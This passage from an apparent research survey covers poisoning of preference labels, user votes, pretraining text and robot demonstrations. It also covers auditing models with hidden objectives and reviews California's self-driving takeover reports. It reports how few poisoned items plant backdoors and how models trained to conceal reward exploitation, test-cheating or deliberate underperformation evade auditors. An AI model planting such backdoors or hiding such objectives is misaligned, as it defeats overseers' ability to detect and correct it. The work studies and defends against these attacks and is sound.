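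The 5% figure is not a safe limit. Rando and Tramèr's experiment assumed that nobody checked the labels, which helps the attacker, but it also used answers from other models, which limited the attacks they could try. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues needed only 0.5% false data to corrupt models trained by DPO, which has no separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that flipped only 0.3% of labels, chosen for their effect. Careful selection does not always help, however, as Rando and Tramèr gained little by altering only the most harmful conversations.

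Results also vary widely between models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with the same attack, in which 3% of the preference pairs rewarded mentions of a company or political topic after a trigger. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 82. Larger models were not reliably safer. The increase fell from 67 points in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to 12 with 13 billion, but rose from 31 points in Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion to 78 with 14 billion.

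A model can learn a false preference without fully acting on it, even when there is no separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained models with DPO on data in which 10% of the preference pairs were false. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answers, but this preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

### False votes from users

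Users of a chatbot have less control than annotators, because they can only write prompts and vote on the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was enough to change a 7-billion-parameter model. The simulated users in their study voted dishonestly, unlike the users whose ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

In one test, 200 of the 2,000 training items contained votes for a false claim about an invented animal. Given a choice between the true and false claims, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. But when asked an open question, it still gave its original answer. Even with 5,000 false votes among 10,000 items, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of open answers.

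Votes for insecure code had a stronger effect. After 200 of them, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it contradict what it has learned.

They also put false answers straight into the training data, rather than getting the model to produce them. The model then repeated the falsehoods in 93% of open answers. An attacker who controls the content of the examples can therefore do much more than one who controls only the votes.

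### Whether the share or the number matters

Adding clean data reduces the share of false items but not their number, and in Hillel and colleagues' tests, the number mattered more. With 100 false votes about financial news mixed with 10,000 genuine items, the model still chose the false report 73% of the time, compared with 34% without false votes.

The strongest evidence comes from text used in pre-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

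Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because it is easy to measure during pre-training. They also found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a third test, they trained a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text weakened this backdoor only slowly.

Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the share of false labels matters more than their number. The attack worked less well when the policy trained twice on data with 3% false labels than when it trained once on data with 5%, although the policy saw more false prompts in total. However, the second round of training only repeated the same prompts. The dataset was always the same size, so the share and the number of different false labels rose together, and the result is compatible with the later findings.

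Demonstrations for robots and vehicles can be just as easy to corrupt. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, took recordings of a program driving a simulated car and added a small visual mark to some images in which the program accelerated. They left every recorded action unchanged. With 2.3% of the images marked, the cloned policy accelerated 96% of the time when the mark appeared, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. The two policies scored about the same on normal drives.

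The harm depended on when the mark appeared. When Kalra and colleagues showed it at 100 random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. Showing it the same number of times at critical moments reduced the score to about −4,700.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, corrupted the training recordings for a real robot arm that picked up a toy brick and placed it on a square. Three false recordings added to 320 clean ones made the robot fail every time its instruction contained a trigger word. Without the trigger, it still succeeded about half the time. With only one false recording, its success rate with the trigger was 6.7%. The word itself explains part of this drop, because the uncorrupted robot succeeded only 27.8% of the time when its instruction contained the word.

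Public collections of robot recordings are much larger. Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need about 230 false recordings to make up 1% of one such collection. If an attack's success depends more on the number of false recordings than on their share, as it does for language models, far fewer would be enough, but nobody has tested this at that scale. The experiment also covered only one task, one robot and one trigger word.

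### Channels without comparable studies

There seem to be no comparable studies of deliberately false overrides. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of a humanoid robot as mixed in quality, but not as dishonest. Systems that store takeovers as demonstrations probably share the weaknesses of demonstrations. A system like RECAP might be especially vulnerable to false overrides because it labels every action by the operator as good. These possibilities still need to be tested, and the lack of evidence doesn't show that overrides are safer than other channels.

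The available studies of action advice mostly use programs as advisers. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites work with malicious agents that give others false advice during training, and *Peer Learning* (2023) includes an adviser that tries to reduce its peers' long-term reward. In *Under the Influence* (2026), one language model gives misleading suggestions to another that is carrying out a task, but this happens after training.

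*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) gives a theoretical analysis of attackers who falsify numeric rewards to lead an agent to a policy of their choice. All these channels still lack a count of how many false items from a person would change a trained agent, which would allow a comparison with preference labels and demonstrations.

### Searching a trained model for a hidden flaw

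In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit its rewards and conceal that objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. In a later game, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

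People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They created 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. Each was then trained not to confess, in one of two ways.

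The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. When it could only chat with the models, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many different texts, which the model under investigation had to continue. When the investigator had to write these texts itself, it did not use the tool in two thirds of attempts and did no better than with chat alone.

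The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. For that group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

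Tools that read a model's internal activity helped in some cases, but investigators often missed the problem even with a useful clue. For example, one model secretly wrote code that recognised the expected tests and returned stored answers. A tool found internal features related to programming problems and their inputs and outputs, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating.

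These success rates may not apply to other audits. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available at the end of 2026, and a stronger one might infer more from the same clues. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges from ordinary training. Their investigator also had no access to the training data, where a flaw can be easier to recognise.

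### Searching the preference data

An auditor with access to the labels can ask which of them made the reward model worse. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. For a comparison d, the estimate is

influence(d) = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on that comparison, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons. The matrix H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the fitted parameters, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. A positive result means giving the comparison more weight would increase the loss on the trusted set.

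Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, the extra reward it gives to the longer answer. Half of the training labels favour the longer answer and half the shorter, so the parameter is zero. In the trusted set, the shorter answer is always better. The gradient on the trusted set is 0.5, H is 0.25, and the gradient of a label for the longer answer is −0.5. That label's influence is −0.5 × 4 × (−0.5) = +1, while that of a label for the shorter answer is −1.

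Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made this practical for language models by compressing the gradients of 15,000 comparisons from 2.4 terabytes to about 4 gigabytes. In one test they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Influence functions detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods did.

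They also applied the method to the original data, without any planted errors. When people checked 100 of the labels it flagged, they judged 47 to be wrong. This makes the method useful for choosing which labels to review, but an auditor who deleted every flagged label would discard slightly more good ones than bad.

The auditor also has to know what kind of error to look for. Min and colleagues used a trusted set of concise answers to find the bias towards length, and a different set to find the bias towards flattery. A backdoor would be harder to find this way, because if the trusted set does not contain the trigger, the false labels may have little effect on the error measured on that set.

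Other methods describe overall patterns in what the labels reward. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference data into readable principles and uses AI annotators to test them. Movva and colleagues' *What's in my human feedback?* (2025) similarly learns interpretable descriptions of preference data. Such descriptions might show that annotators favoured long or agreeable answers. But they could easily leave out 0.5% of the labels, which was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model. *SAFER* instead uses features inside the reward model to identify individual problem labels.

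### What a log entry can establish

All these methods need a record of the guidance. Suppose the lava-grid agent is in cell 33, where moving right would take it into the lava, and the person wants it to go up instead. The table gives a fairly complete log entry for each kind of guidance.

| Guidance | Example of a log entry |
|---|---|
| Override | 14:02:07, operator 3, cell 33: agent proposed right, system executed up, reason "lava" |
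| Action advice | 14:02:07, adviser 3, cell 33: suggested up, chance of right fell from 0.40 to 0.18, agent went up |
| Evaluative feedback | 14:02:08, trainer 3: pressed "wrong", system applied it to the step from cell 34 to cell 33 |
| Preference comparison | 14:05:30, annotator 3: preferred route A to route B, both from policy version 12 |
| Demonstration | 14:02:07, demonstrator 3, cell 33: went up |

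Every kind of entry can include who gave the guidance, but real records often leave this out. According to Min and colleagues, a typical comparison consists only of a prompt, two answers and a label. An auditor who found one false label in such a dataset would have no direct way to find the same annotator's other labels.

The log entry for an override records both what the agent proposed and what it did, which is the clearest evidence that a person changed its behaviour at that moment. An entry for advice is less conclusive, because the agent might have taken the advised action anyway. With evaluative feedback, the agent has already acted, so its choice is known, but the system may have applied the judgement to the wrong step. A demonstration usually doesn't show what the agent would have proposed, because the agent was not in control.

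In this table, only the override includes a reason, and only because the interface prompted the operator for one. Other interfaces could do the same, though this would mean more work for the person. The answers would be useful but not conclusive, since people may not know exactly why they acted, and a dishonest operator can write anything.

An auditor cannot tell from any of the entries how the guidance affected the agent's later behaviour. That requires knowing what the agent learned from the guidance, which can differ from what the person meant.

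### Why demonstrations and reward models hide reasons

A demonstration shows what a person did but not which features of the situation mattered to them. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from recordings in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The person looks for the cup, but the robot may learn to find it by looking for the bowl. Its policy would fit every recording, including any new ones with the same arrangement, so the mistake would show only when somebody moved the bowl.

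*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, identifies a policy's reliance on misleading features as a fundamental problem in learning from demonstrations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a common form of this problem, in which the misleading feature is the person's previous action. If a driver changes actions only once every 20 steps, a policy that always repeats the last action will match 95% of the recording. But if the car stops, the policy may never start it again.

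De Haan and colleagues' solution is to learn policies under different assumptions about which features matter, then use targeted interventions to find out which assumption is right. As of 2019, they had only confirmed that this works in fairly simple synthetic settings. An auditor can use the same principle by moving the bowl and watching what the robot does, but only if they suspect that the bowl affects its behavior.

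Kalra and colleagues' attack deliberately creates causal confusion. The mark appears only when the driver accelerates, so the policy learns to accelerate in response to it. Every action the driver took was correct, so an auditor who checked only those actions would find nothing wrong.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models relied on the wrong features even after learning from large numbers of comparisons.

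Reward models also don't record which annotators disagreed. If one answer wins 73% of its comparisons with another, every annotator may have found the choice difficult and picked that answer about 73% of the time, or 73% of the annotators may have firmly preferred it while the rest firmly preferred the other. The reward model gives the same score in both cases, so only the original labels, with the annotators' identities, can distinguish them.

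### California's record of takeovers

California has some of the most extensive public records of overrides. Until April 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars there had to file annual reports of every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For driverless cars, it covered deactivating the technology when safety required it. The last annual reports covered more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV (2026).

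The reports were a poor way to compare companies, because the definition of a disengagement depended on someone's judgement of what safety required. Suppose two companies test identical cars on the same roads for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and reports 100 disengagements. The other tells them to wait for clear danger, and reports 10. The second company's cars look ten times better, although its drivers may be taking more risks.

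The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that the reports provided no meaningful insight into safety. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it objects that they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Commenters had also argued that the requirement could lead to burdensome reporting of events unrelated to safety. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog had earlier defended the reports for giving the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology", in a statement quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International.

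Precautionary takeovers make a company's total number of takeovers hard to interpret, but each one still shows that a person did not trust what the car was about to do.

The rules adopted on April 28, 2026 ended the disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead:

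- system failures that led a test driver to take over
- hard braking during tests
- driverless cars that get stuck in traffic and need someone to drive or retrieve them
- total miles driven

Apart from braking, these requirements also cover cars in commercial service, which were exempt from the old reports.

The new record is more closely tied to safety, but it may leave out some important overrides. If a driver takes over because the car's software is working normally but misjudges a cyclist, it isn't clear that this counts as a system failure. Yet such a takeover would be useful both to an auditor and to a system that learns from corrections.

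The new rules also distinguish remote drivers, who override the car by controlling it, from remote assistants, who give it information or advice so that it can continue. A stopped car counts as immobilized only if somebody has to drive or retrieve it, so a stop does not count if an assistant's advice gets the car moving again. The public record of advice is therefore likely to be less complete than the record of overrides.

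An audit also depends on the company that keeps the record to show all of it. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked them into its path. The state withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging.

### Tracing an effect to its source

A good log makes the input traceable, especially when the input is an override. If nobody trains on the override, its direct effect on the agent is also clear, since it consists of the replaced action and what followed from it. Once an override becomes training data, its later effects are as hard to trace as those of a preference label or demonstration, because each item slightly changes parameters that the network also uses in many other situations.

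The direct way to measure an item's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this separately for each of Min and colleagues' 15,000 comparisons would take 15,000 training runs. Influence functions need much less computation, but in this case they estimate the effect on the reward model's error, not on what a policy trained on that reward model will do.

Removing everything from one person or source takes only one new training run, if the log identifies the source. But this test can give the wrong answer. Suppose two websites each contribute 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues planted. Removing either site leaves 250 documents, which is enough to keep the backdoor, so each site would seem harmless when tested alone. The auditor would find the cause only by removing both.
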